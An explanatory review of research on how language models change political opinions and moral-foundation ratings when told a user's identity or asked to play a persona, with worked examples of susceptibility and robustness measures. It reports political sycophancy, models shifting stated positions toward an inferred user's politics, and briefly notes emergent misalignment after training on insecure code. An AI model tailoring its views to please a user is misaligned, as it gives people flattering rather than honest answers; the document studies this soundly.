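# Which Values Language Models Change When Told Who Someone Is, and Which They Keep

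## Identity cues, moral foundations and the idea of a stable core

Large language models often change their answers to political and moral questions when someone tells them who the user is or asks them to play a character with a given background. Researchers have measured these changes with policy questions, questionnaires from moral psychology and statements about harmful acts, and the size of the change differs a lot between the three. Some researchers have concluded that models tailor many of their values to the person but keep a few, above all the avoidance of harm.

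Suppose someone asks a model, without saying anything about themselves, whether the government should raise income tax on high earners, whether every child should learn respect for authority, and whether hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. These answers are the baseline. The person then says they are a traditional conservative and asks again. The model's answer on tax moves to the right and it speaks more warmly of authority, but its answer about the animal stays the same.

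The example is made up, and so is the tax question (the other two follow items in a real questionnaire), but separate experiments have produced each part of the pattern. On policy, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on news items on subjects such as the economy and energy. All 13 moved toward the position they inferred from a label describing the user, and the two most changeable moved by up to 9 points toward right-leaning users, on a scale from -10 (far left) to +10 (far right). On authority, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models play a traditionalist who insists that Christmas belongs in December, and the average weight on authority rose from 2.55 to 4.58 on a scale from 0 to 5. On cruelty, Lee, Lee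 and Cho (2024), in *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, had models play 200 invented people, and over 90 percent of the answers from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly endorsed the statement about the animal. These experiments used different models and different cues, so together they are not a single test of the whole pattern.

### Two kinds of identity cue

An identity cue is any statement in a prompt or conversation about who someone is, such as their politics, religion or country. A *user identity* is a cue about the person the model is talking to. An *assigned persona* is an identity the model has to speak as. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of German policy statements, uses "I am" for the user and "You are" for the persona.

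User identities can reach a model in several ways. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) stated the user's political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status in one line of the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Fu and colleagues supplied a short profile of one of nine American political types defined by the Pew Research Center. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, had scripted users reveal their politics in small talk before asking their question, which is closer to how people use these products. Persona prompts vary just as much. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used the four words "You are politically liberal", Costa and colleagues used one-line character sketches, and Lee and colleagues listed a dozen or so demographic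 facts. The terminology can be confusing because several of these researchers use "persona" to mean a description of the user.

The meaning of a changed answer depends on the kind of cue. A model that is told to play a traditionalist and then rates obedience highly is following instructions. If it does the same because the user mentioned being a traditionalist, it is adapting its views to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. When the cue describes the user, an unchanged answer may mean that the model is keeping to its values, but when the cue assigns a persona, it may only mean that the model failed to play the role.

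Batzner and colleagues found that telling a model who the user is ("I am") and assigning it a persona ("You are") influenced its answers similarly. Fu and colleagues used both cues at once on five models and found that the persona mostly affected the model's starting position. It explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion then moved the model. These findings are compatible because Batzner and colleagues tested each cue alone, while Fu and colleagues tested whether one changes the effect of the other. Comparing kinds of values is still difficult, because much of the evidence on moral foundations comes from assigned personas and much of the recent evidence on policy opinions comes from user identities. Any difference between the two may partly come from the type of cue.

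### Moral foundations theory and its questionnaire

Moral foundations theory is an account of why people disagree about right and wrong. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph surveyed lists of virtues from many cultures and identified five concerns that are widespread and have a plausible evolutionary origin. Care goes back to protecting the vulnerable, fairness to exchanging favors, loyalty to living in competing coalitions, authority to primate hierarchies, and purity to disgust and avoiding contamination. On this theory, the foundations are inborn but can be modified, and each culture builds its own virtues on them.

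Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, group the moral foundations by how they restrain selfishness. Care and fairness are the *individualizing foundations* because they supply the intuitions behind protecting individuals directly, through rights and welfare. Loyalty, authority and purity are the *binding foundations* because they strengthen groups and institutions and tie people into roles and duties. Psychologists had until then mostly equated morality with justice, rights and welfare, which left out the central concerns of many conservatives and many non-Western cultures. American liberals and conservatives differ most on the binding foundations, so a political cue should change those scores first. Graham and colleagues warn, though, that the split does not match left and right everywhere, since socialist movements have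 often put the group before the individual.

The usual instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham, Nosek and colleagues presented in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011) as a way to measure the full range of moral concerns. It has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as "Whether or not someone was cruel", is to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). For the other half, they rate their agreement with a statement, also from 0 to 5. Two extra items, including one on whether being good at math bears on right and wrong, detect inattentive respondents. The statements in the table come from Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008).

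| Foundation | Group | One item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Individualizing | "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal." |
| Fairness | Individualizing | "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." |
| Loyalty | Binding | "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself." |
| Authority | Binding | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." |
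| Purity | Binding | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." |

Researchers who test models usually put each item to the model separately, many times over, and average the ratings for each foundation.

Some studies use Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values instead. Schwartz used surveys of what people hold important in life to identify ten types of values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for the people close to one, universalism is concern for all people and for nature, and power is status and control over others. In the matching questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people, such as someone who finds it important to think up new ideas, and rate how much they resemble each one. Benevolence and universalism are the closest of the ten to care, though neither is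 the same as it, and power is the furthest from it.

### The stable-core hypothesis and its rivals

The stable-core hypothesis holds that any identity cue shifts a model's policy opinions and its scores on loyalty, authority and purity, shifts its scores on care and fairness only slightly, and does not change its judgments of serious harm (verdicts that a specific injury or cruelty to others is wrong). A single cue that reliably reversed a verdict on torture would refute the claim about serious harm. The claim about care and fairness is harder to test, because a shift counts as slight only in comparison with other shifts.

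Lee and colleagues come closest to claiming that models have a stable core of values. They gave moral and value questionnaires to seven models, each playing 200 invented people, and about 60 percent of the answers to a question were the same. Agreement was strongest on harm and fairness items and weaker on authority. From this, they describe some values as deeply embedded and others as open to influence from the persona.

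Their data are messier than that summary. Only about half the answers endorsed the table's statement on justice, a fairness item, which is roughly the same share as for the statement on respect for authority. Their other main support is that three separate batches of 200 personas gave almost identical results, with correlations generally above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two large random batches will agree on average even if individual personas shift answers strongly in opposite directions. The personas were also weak cues. A program picked each attribute at random, producing, for example, a divorced Black Muslim farm manager who was born in Macao, lives in Italy, never got past early childhood education and has an income of 10 out of 10. It is hard to say what such a person should think about authority, so a model that falls back on its default answer has not shown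 much resistance to the persona.

One rival reading is that every value moves if the cue is strong enough. Abdulhai and colleagues found an early example in GPT-3, a model long since superseded. Its MFQ scores stayed fairly steady when the questions followed unrelated passages of dialogue from books. But the researchers also searched for and found prompts that pushed a particular foundation to the top, and the change carried over into behavior. The model gave 39 percent less to a charity under the prompt that stressed harm than under the one that stressed loyalty. In a newer example from Costa and colleagues, 15 models average 4.11 out of 5 on care with no persona, but 2.91 when playing a skeptical statistician who worries about misread data.

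The statistician persona also shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. Nothing in its description suggests indifference to suffering, yet its care rating fell by about 1.2 points. The other four foundations each fell by about 0.9 points, so the model may be giving low ratings because it is playing a character who is cautious about everything. If so, the persona has changed how the model uses the scale, not what it values.

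The other rival explanation is that the whole pattern comes from the measuring scales. Care starts so close to 5 that it has little room to rise, whatever the cue. The MFQ itself may also contribute. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found that existing statistical models, which sort the questionnaire's items into foundations, fitted people's answers poorly. With data from 464,229 respondents, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, got a much better fit once they allowed for the difference between relevance items and agreement items. An MFQ score therefore partly reflects the form of the question. Graham and colleagues (2009) also cautioned that relevance ratings are best understood as people's theories about their own moral judgment, which may not match how they judge an actual case. This applies to models too, perhaps even more,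 since a model can rate compassion highly on a questionnaire and still answer a concrete question some other way.

Distinguishing the three readings requires experiments that vary what Lee and colleagues held constant. If models have a stable core, care scores should hold steady even when the cue is pointed and the scores have room to move in both directions. If the result depends on cue strength, care scores should change as the cue becomes more pointed. If the scales are responsible, the difference between care and purity should shrink once the questions give both scores the same room to move.

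### Why shifts on different scales do not compare

The 9-point shift in the policy experiment and the rise of about 2 points for authority are nearly equal relative to their scales. The policy shift covers 45 percent of a scale from -10 to +10, and the authority shift covers 41 percent of the MFQ scale from 0 to 5. Authority started at 2.55, so it rose 83 percent of the distance to the top of its scale. A policy answer that started near zero would have moved 90 percent of the distance to the end of its scale.

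Even after these conversions, the figures are less comparable than they look, because they measure different things. The 9 points are the largest movement in the two most changeable of 13 models, and the 2 points are an average over 15 models for a persona that Costa and colleagues chose because it had a large effect. A zero on the MFQ means that a concern doesn't matter at all, while a zero on the policy scale is the midpoint between two sides. The model picks its own number on the MFQ, but in the policy experiment three other models scored the slant of a commentary of up to 200 words. Their averaged scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63 in a check on 100 responses. The studies also handled refusals differently. Fu and colleagues left them out of their averages, Costa and colleagues dropped any persona for which a model would not give a valid rating, and Timoneda counted refusals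 as a result.

Scores from the same questionnaire can also be on different scales. The printed MFQ adds up six answers per foundation, so scores run from 0 to 30. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care, or about 3.4 on the 0 to 5 scale used for models. *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* coded the relevance ratings from 1 to 6, as Lee and colleagues did with their six answer options. This raises every score by one point but leaves the differences between scores unchanged. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions* used a newer version, the MFQ-2, which has 36 items on a five-point scale and splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Its scores can't be converted to scores on the older version. Results from GermanPartiesQA can't be converted either. A typical one is that a first-person prompt raised a model's agreement with the conservative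 CDU-CSU by 8.7 percentage points.

A two-point shift could mean a transformed moral profile or a mild change of tone, depending on the scale. The safest comparisons are within a single study, where the same models answered different kinds of questions under the same cue and on the same scale.

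## How far each moral foundation moves when a model plays a persona

In the persona benchmark that Costa and colleagues released in November 2025 and have since revised, 15 models rated the same 30 MFQ items from 0 to 5 while playing the same set of roles. Across the models, ratings for care and fairness varied from persona to persona about two thirds as much as ratings for purity, loyalty and authority. A few personas still lowered care and fairness by a full point.

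### How the benchmark works

The researchers sampled 100 character descriptions from a large collection of synthetic personas. Most are one line about a job, a hobby or a home town. The characters include a moose researcher, a chef looking for Mediterranean ingredients, someone learning Latvian, and a factory worker fighting for compensation after an injury. A few descriptions hint at a moral outlook, such as that of a deeply religious relative who wants to share the faith, but none names a political party or calls the character left-wing or right-wing. A model playing the moose researcher has to guess the character's views on chastity, so the benchmark mostly measures what models infer from everyday details.

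Each prompt contained the role-play instruction, the persona description and only one MFQ item, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The model had to start its reply with a whole number from 0 to 5 and explain it afterwards, so the explanation could not influence the rating. The researchers repeated every combination of persona and item 10 times, which makes 30,000 requests per model. They tested two Claude 4.5 models, two versions each of DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Llama 4, and five models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 series. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's output, to 0.1 for all of them. At that setting, a model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

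Some replies opened with "As a ..." instead of a number and gave the rating later or never. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 1,924 of its 30,000 requests, and GPT-4.1 did it in 4. The researchers then retried up to 40 times and accepted a rating from anywhere in the reply. In an earlier version of the paper, dropping any persona with a missing rating removed nine personas for every model, including a football fan and the skeptical statistician, who both change the scores a lot. In the current version, the missing personas differ from model to model. Losing personas like these probably makes models look slightly less changeable than they are.

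### Susceptibility and robustness worked by hand

The benchmark has two measures. Moral susceptibility (S) captures how much a model's ratings differ from one persona to another. For each item, the researchers average the 10 ratings that a persona gave, and then take the standard deviation of these averages across the personas, τ. Susceptibility is the average τ over all the items:

S = average of τ over all items, with τ = √(average over personas of (persona's mean rating − mean of all personas)²)

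Moral robustness (R) captures how closely a model repeats itself. For each pair of persona and item, the researchers take the standard deviation σ of the 10 ratings. They average σ over all the pairs and divide 1 by the result:

R = 1 / (average of σ over all pairs of persona and item)

Suppose a model plays two characters, a drill sergeant and a punk guitarist, and rates two MFQ statements three times each. One is about hurting a defenseless animal, and the other is about children learning respect for authority.

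| Persona | Hurting an animal (care) | Respect for authority (authority) |
|---|---|---|
| Drill sergeant | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Punk guitarist | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 1, 2 |

On the animal statement, the two personas average 4 and 5. Each is 0.5 from their mean of 4.5, so τ is 0.5. On authority, they average 4 and 1. Each is 1.5 from their mean of 2.5, so τ is 1.5. Susceptibility is the average of the two τ values, which is 1.0. Susceptibility for a single foundation uses only that foundation's items, so it is 0.5 for care and 1.5 for authority.

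Robustness, R, depends on how much the three ratings in each cell vary. Both personas give the same rating every time on the animal statement, so the standard deviation σ is 0 in both cells. The ratings 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 0 and 1 away from their mean. The squares of these distances add up to 2, and dividing by one less than the number of repeats gives a variance of 1, so σ is 1. The guitarist's ratings of 0, 1 and 2 also give a σ of 1. The four values of σ average 0.5, and R is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2.

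If the sergeant had rated authority 4 every time and the guitarist 1 every time, R would be infinite, but S would still be 1.0. A model can give the same rating each time it plays a persona and still give different ratings for different personas.

On a scale from 0 to 5, τ can reach at most 2.5, when half the personas average 0 and the other half average 5. A τ of 1 corresponds to two equal groups of personas 2 points apart. The calculation compares personas with each other, so it misses any shift that all of them share. It also works item by item, so it can exceed the spread in the foundation scores. For example, two personas who swap their ratings on two purity items have the same purity score but still add to susceptibility.

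### The order of the five foundations

The paper lists each model's susceptibility for each moral foundation. The averages over the 15 models in this table are calculated from those figures.

| Foundation | Group | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Individualizing | 0.55 |
| Care | Individualizing | 0.63 |
| Authority | Binding | 0.86 |
| Loyalty | Binding | 0.89 |
| Purity | Binding | 0.98 |

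Personas differ about one and a half times as much on the three binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) as on care and fairness, with an average spread of 0.91 compared with 0.59, though care and fairness also have less room to rise. If the personas formed two equal camps, the camps would be about 2 points apart on purity and 1.1 points apart on fairness.

The binding average exceeds the average for care and fairness in all 15 models. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one company's training, although the models aren't 15 independent tests, because several are different sizes of the same product. The ratio between the two averages varies widely. It is 2.7 in Llama 4 Scout but only about 1.1 in GPT-4.1 Nano. Most of this gap comes from care and fairness, which average about 0.33 in Llama 4 Scout and about 0.7 in GPT-4.1 Nano. The binding averages are closer,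 at 0.89 and 0.76.

GPT-4.1 Nano is also unusual without a persona. It rates loyalty at 3.65 and purity at 3.52, close to its 3.85 for care, while GPT-4.1, the largest model of the series, rates them at 1.42 and 0.98. Nano barely distinguishes the two groups of foundations in its own answers, and it also varies them by similar amounts when it plays a character.

The order within the two groups is less certain. The standard errors for a single model are mostly between 0.04 and 0.06, so the difference between authority (0.86) and loyalty (0.89) means little. Purity varies the most on average, but GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4o vary slightly more on loyalty, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 purity varies the least of the three binding foundations. In two of the 15 models, care varies more than authority. This does not refute the stable-core hypothesis, which allows small shifts in care, but it shows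 that the ranking of individual foundations holds on average and not in every model.

### The Christmas traditionalist and the football ultra

Susceptibility is an average over 100 mostly bland personas, so the paper also gives full profiles for three that change the scores a lot: the skeptical statistician, the Christmas traditionalist (persona 25) and a football ultra (persona 75). When models play the traditionalist, their purity score rises by more than 2 points from 1.95, about as much as their authority score does, and their care score hardly changes.

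The description mentions a strict view about the calendar and the word "traditionalist", but nothing about obedience, chastity or disgust. The models still produce a coherent conservative character, with high authority and purity and no loss of compassion. Moral foundations theory would predict this for such a person, but it is also a stereotype that the models may have picked up from text about conservatives.

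The next table includes Persona 75, a member of ultrAslan, the hardcore fan group of the Istanbul football club Galatasaray. It also includes two less extreme characters, a resident of the Italian village of Torregaveta who takes local pride seriously and a real estate developer in Ho Chi Minh City who is always looking for investments. The scores come from the earlier version of the paper, which also covered three GPT-5 models, so the averages without a persona differ from those of the 15 models by up to 0.1.

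| Foundation | No persona | Average persona | Football ultra | Proud villager | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.50 | 3.18 |
| Fairness | 4.36 | 4.25 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 3.33 |
| Loyalty | 2.45 | 3.16 | 4.72 | 4.44 | 3.65 |
| Authority | 2.49 | 2.83 | 3.23 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| Purity | 1.94 | 2.40 | 3.06 | 3.87 | 1.88 |

The football ultra persona raises loyalty by 2.27 points over the score without a persona, but care by only 0.09. A devoted fan would be expected to value loyalty, but purity also rises by more than a point, and supporting Galatasaray has no obvious connection with purity. The proud villager shows the same spillover more strongly, with gains of between 1.5 and 2 points on all three binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity). Models seem to associate attachment to a group with respect for hierarchy and a sense of the sacred.

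The developer is the important exception to the stable core. When models play this role, their care falls by 0.9 points and their fairness by 1.0, while purity doesn't change. The only clue to the character's values is an interest in investment opportunities. So care holds and the binding foundations move for characters who are traditional or attached to a group, but care and fairness fall for a character who is out for profit.

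In the column for the average persona, loyalty is about 0.7 points above the baseline, purity 0.5 and authority 0.3, while care and fairness differ from it by only about 0.1 each. The models' default character appears to be less attached to groups and traditions than the characters they play when given a job and a home town. Susceptibility doesn't capture this shift because the formula for S subtracts out changes common to the personas. The difference between loyalty and care is therefore larger when measured from the baseline than susceptibility alone suggests.

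The baselines differ a lot between models. Without a persona, GPT-4o Mini rates care at 5.00 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.00, while the other models lie between 3.5 and 4.6. An average rise of 0.1 can therefore combine a large rise in one model with a fall in another.

### A model that repeats itself still follows the persona

In this benchmark, "moral robustness" measures only how closely a model's answers agree across 10 repeats, not whether the model keeps its values when it changes roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores highest, at about 108, and DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast score lowest, at about 3.3. The Claude models as a group are roughly 30 times as robust as the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models.

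If nine of 10 ratings agree and one differs by a single point, the standard deviation is about 0.32. Claude Sonnet 4.5's robustness corresponds to one rating differing by a point in about 3 percent of its pairs of persona and item, with all 10 ratings identical in the other pairs. A robustness of 3.3 corresponds to one such difference in almost every pair. Even the least robust models are therefore fairly consistent, and the ratio of 30 to 1 makes the gap sound larger than it is.

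Claude Sonnet 4.5's susceptibility is about average. It scores 0.88 on loyalty and 0.87 on authority, almost exactly the averages of the 15 models, and is below average only on purity (0.81 against 0.98). Llama 4 Scout has a slightly lower susceptibility on loyalty, 0.85, although its repeated loyalty ratings vary about 29 times as much. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the traditionalist and then the developer, its values change about as much as other models' do, but it gives nearly the same answer each time it plays the same persona. Across the 15 models, the two measures are almost uncorrelated (-0.03).

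Robustness also depends heavily on the temperature. A model assigns each possible rating n a score z, and the temperature T turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of n = exp(z_n / T) / (sum of exp(z_m / T) over all six ratings m)

If a model gives a 4 with a probability of 60 percent and a 5 with 40 percent at a temperature of 1, then at 0.1 the ratio of 1.5 between the two probabilities is raised to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model gives a 4 in 98 percent of cases. The standard deviation drops from 0.49 to 0.13, and the robustness for this pair rises from about 2 to almost 8. The mean rating changes less, from 4.4 to 4.02. When the researchers calculated both measures for the five GPT models directly from the probabilities of the six ratings, they also found that robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed only moderately. They checked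 some of these curves against 50 actual repeats at three higher temperatures, and the two methods agreed well.

This makes susceptibility the more useful measure for comparing foundations. It also differs much less between models than robustness does, ranging from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini (with Llama 4 Scout almost level) to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Model family explains 96 percent of the variation in robustness on a logarithmic scale but has no statistically reliable effect on susceptibility, which the researchers take as a sign that susceptibility comes mainly from pre-training.

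In the abstract of a 2025 conference version, Costa and colleagues reported that larger models were clearly more susceptible than smaller ones in the same series. That claim did not hold up in the revised paper, where each step up in size adds about 0.06 to susceptibility, with a standard error of 0.035. The researchers now describe the tendency as mild.

Higher susceptibility does not always mean that a model has a richer sense of character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) used the same 100 personas and found that training four models to write insecure code raised their susceptibility by 70 percent on average, largely because they then gave more ratings of 0 and 5.

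### Personas built from survey answers

One-line sketches leave it to chance whether a character has religious or national commitments. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, specified these commitments instead. They took ten variables from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and religious values:

- religiosity
- national pride
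- what people want children to learn
- attitudes to contested acts such as abortion and divorce
- trust in other people
- political participation
- happiness
- views on gender equality
- tolerance of minorities
- materialism, which here means ranking economic and physical security above freedom and self-expression

Each variable has two to four possible values, and the researchers used every combination, 93,312 in all.

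For each combination, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20B wrote a profile of roughly 400 words. It gave the person a name, age, occupation and country, and described in a sentence or two how each of the ten values shows in their daily life. Anthropologists reviewed a sample of the profiles for plausibility. The model then received the profile as its own identity and answered the whole MFQ-2 in a single reply. The researchers repeated the procedure with two other small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

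In a real population, religious people also tend to be prouder of their country, which makes it hard to tell which of the two goes with a higher score. The profiles here cover every combination of the variables, so each level of religiosity occurs equally often with every level of pride, and the average for one variable isn't skewed by the other nine. But many of the profiles describe people who hardly exist, such as a devout believer with strict views on obedience who finds abortion always justifiable. The age range is also narrow, with nearly 99 percent of the characters between 30 and 49 years old.

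For each foundation, the table shows the average scores of gpt-oss-20B's personas, on a scale of 1 to 5, for the variable with the largest effect among those the study reports. The MFQ-2 has two fairness scores. Equality is about equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality is about reward in line with contribution.

| Foundation | Variable | From | To | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | National pride: not proud at all → very proud | 2.77 | 4.61 | +1.84 |
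| Purity | Religion: not at all important → quite important | 2.55 | 4.09 | +1.53 |
| Equality | Priorities: security → freedom and self-expression | 1.81 | 2.76 | +0.94 |
| Authority | Religion: not at all important → very important | 3.53 | 4.42 | +0.89 |
| Care | Priorities: security → freedom and self-expression | 4.14 | 4.82 | +0.68 |
| Proportionality | Priorities: security → freedom and self-expression | 4.82 | 4.19 | -0.62 |

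Purity rises further when religion is very important to the persona. Each average covers more than 23,000 personas, so chance accounts for very little of these differences.

Greco and colleagues conclude that loyalty, authority and purity vary with culture, while care, equality and, to a lesser extent, proportionality appear to be culturally invariant. Their results support the distinction between care and both loyalty and purity, but not the claim about equality. Equality changes by 0.94 points with the persona's priorities, slightly more than authority changes with religion.

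The researchers base their conclusion partly on the share of personas that score 4 or higher. For loyalty, this share rises from 1 percent among personas who are not proud of their country to 92 percent among the very proud. For equality, it rises only from 0.1 to 4 percent, because gpt-oss-20B gives nearly every persona a low equality score, and an increase in the average from 1.8 to 2.8 still leaves most personas below 4. Counting high scores therefore makes equality look fixed even though its average moves by almost a quarter of the scale. Care varies even by this count, with the share rising from 71 percent among personas who put security first to 96 percent among those who put freedom and self-expression first.

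A better argument for the researchers' view is that authority responds to more of the ten variables. To find out which variables matter for each foundation, they had Gemini 3 Pro rate how each value of each variable should affect it, and then searched for the smallest set of variables whose ratings tracked the personas' actual answers. For authority, the set is religion, child-rearing, gender equality, national pride and tolerance. Changing all five from one extreme to the other would raise authority by about 3.5 points if their separate effects added up. For equality, the set contains only the persona's priorities. So a single cue moves equality and authority about equally, but a full traditionalist profile would move authority much further than equality.

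Care is again hard to classify, because the effects of the six variables in its set add up to about 2.3 points. The totals for care and authority are both too high, since scores can't go above 5 and most personas already score near that limit on care. They still indicate that care varies, though less than authority.

The other two models show mostly the same pattern. In all three, national pride is tied to loyalty, religion to purity, and the persona's priorities to both equality and proportionality. Loyalty, authority and purity show the clearest differences between cultural groups in every model. The models differ most on care, for which the procedure selects only religion in Qwen3.5-9B but six or more variables in gpt-oss-20B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. This suggests that no single cultural trait is strongly linked to care in all three models.

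The choice of variables makes large shifts more likely on the binding foundations. Describing someone as very proud of their nation nearly determines the answers to the loyalty items, and describing a devout believer does the same for purity. None of the ten variables describes how a person reacts to suffering. Greco and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that they expected stronger effects on the binding foundations given attributes such as religiosity and national pride. Their results are good evidence that cultural cues move loyalty and purity a long way, but weaker evidence that care resists persona cues in general, because no persona in the study was designed to be callous or unusually kind. Even a hint of selfishness can lower care by almost a point, as it did for the developer who is only looking for investments, one of Costa and colleagues' 100 characters.

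## Whether care and fairness are fixed or only near the top of the scale

In Costa and colleagues' benchmark, ratings of care and fairness varied less between personas than ratings of the binding foundations, but models already rated care and fairness above 4 out of 5 without a persona. Ratings that high have little room to rise, so the small spread could come from the scale rather than the models' values. Lee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the values themselves are fixed.

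### The case for fixed values

Lee and colleagues use *inertia* to mean a model's tendency to keep giving the same answer whatever persona it plays. Between April and June 2024 they gave the 30 MFQ items and 57 items on Schwartz's basic values to Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3. All seven models are more than two years old, and only GPT-4o also appears in Costa and colleagues' benchmark. In the peer-reviewed version, *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, Lee, Lee and Cho make the same central claim, that harm avoidance and fairness stay skewed in one direction across personas.

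The personas covered 100 countries, ages from 20 to 80, seven religious denominations and people with no religion. The prompt told the model to think from the person's perspective and pick one of six options. On average, about 60 percent of answers fell on a single option, although answers should have spread out if the models had adapted fully to such different people. The share was above 95 percent for some questions. Even for the least uniform questions it was around 40 percent, and answers on the neighboring options leaned the same way.

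The table shows how often both Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly endorsed six of the MFQ statements.

| Statement, shortened | Foundation | Strong endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst acts | Care | at least 90% |
| Compassion for the suffering is the most crucial virtue | Care | at least 70% |
| Laws should above all treat everyone fairly | Fairness | at least 70% |
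| All children need to learn respect for authority | Authority | about 50% |
| Justice is the most important requirement for a society | Fairness | about 50% |
| It can never be right to kill a human being | Care | at least 50% |

The three statements at the top are all about care or fairness. When these models played people as different as a Hindu clerk and a Catholic farm worker, they nearly always condemned cruelty to animals.

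The last row makes it hard to treat care as one fixed value. The statement about killing belongs to the care foundation, yet it did no better than the statement on authority. It measures something besides compassion, since a compassionate person can believe that killing in self-defense is sometimes right. The 90 percent figure is for a single statement that few people of any background would reject.

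The preference for care is also much stronger in some models than in others. Lee and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating over the whole questionnaire from its score on each foundation. In the first set of personas, Llama 3 8B scored 0.89 on care and -0.58 on authority. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.09 and -0.03, so across its personas it gave the two almost equal weight.

### What an average over 200 personas hides

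Lee and colleagues also report that the average answers to the questions correlate almost perfectly between their three sets of personas. For the MFQ, the correlations ranged from 0.989 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.997 for GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that the biases are deeply rooted in the models.

But averages hide the differences between personas. Suppose two sets of four personas rate three statements from 0 to 5.

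| Statement | Set 1 | Average | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurting an animal | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Respect for authority | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 5, 5, 1 | 3 |
| Chastity | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2 |

The averages are 5, 3 and 2 in both sets, so they correlate perfectly, even though the personas are 4 points apart on authority and on chastity. A model could therefore follow its personas this closely and still pass the test.

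Real sets of 200 won't match exactly, but they come very close. If V is the variance of the averages from one question to the next, s is the standard deviation of the personas' answers to one question, and n is the number of personas in a set, the expected correlation between two sets is roughly

r = V / (V + s²/n)

With V = 1, s = 1 and n = 200, r is 0.995. A spread of s = 1 is about what Costa and colleagues measured for purity, the foundation that varied the most. Doubling s to 2, close to the maximum of 2.5, only lowers r to 0.98. V = 1 is an assumed value, but with V = 0.5 and s = 1, r is still 0.99. We would expect correlations this high from a model whose personas differ a good deal.

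The same problem affects Lee and colleagues' finding that the variance of the scores fell steadily as they added more personas. They took this as a sign of deeper structure in the models, but averaging over more personas would reduce the variance anyway, just as the average of repeated dice rolls settles down as the number of rolls grows. The lower variance for harm and fairness than for the other dimensions is informative because it was present from the start.

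The figure of 60 percent is better evidence because it counts individual answers, but it may show less inertia than it seems to. If 60 percent of the answers fall on one option and 20 percent on each of its neighbors, the standard deviation is about 0.63, just below the range of susceptibility in Costa and colleagues' benchmark, 0.66 to 1.04. One group of researchers wrote about inertia and the other about susceptibility, but they may have found fairly similar spreads. GPT-4o condemned cruelty to animals in over 90 percent of Lee and colleagues' role-plays, and in Costa and colleagues' benchmark its care ratings varied by 0.66 between personas, slightly more than the average model's.

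### How much room care has to vary

The spread between personas has an upper limit that depends on their average rating. Suppose the personas' ratings x of an item lie between 0 and 5 and have the mean m. Since x is never above 5, x² is never above 5x, and so the average of x² is at most 5m. The variance is the average of x² minus m², which makes it at most 5m − m². The standard deviation therefore has the limit

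maximum spread = √(m(5 − m))

The ratings reach this limit only if every persona answers either 0 or 5. The limit is 2.5 at a mean of 2.5, 2 at a mean of 4, 1.5 at 4.5 and 0.7 at 4.9, so ratings of an item with a mean near 5 can't vary much between personas.

The table divides the average susceptibility of the 15 models by this limit, with the models' average score without a persona as m.

| Foundation | Score without persona | Maximum spread | Susceptibility | Share of maximum |
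|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.11 | 1.91 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 1.61 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Authority | 2.55 | 2.50 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 2.50 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Purity | 1.95 | 2.44 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

The binding foundations vary about 1.5 times as much as care and fairness when variation is measured in points, but only about 1.1 times as much when it is measured as a share of the variation possible. On the second measure, authority varies about as much as fairness, and only purity still varies noticeably more.

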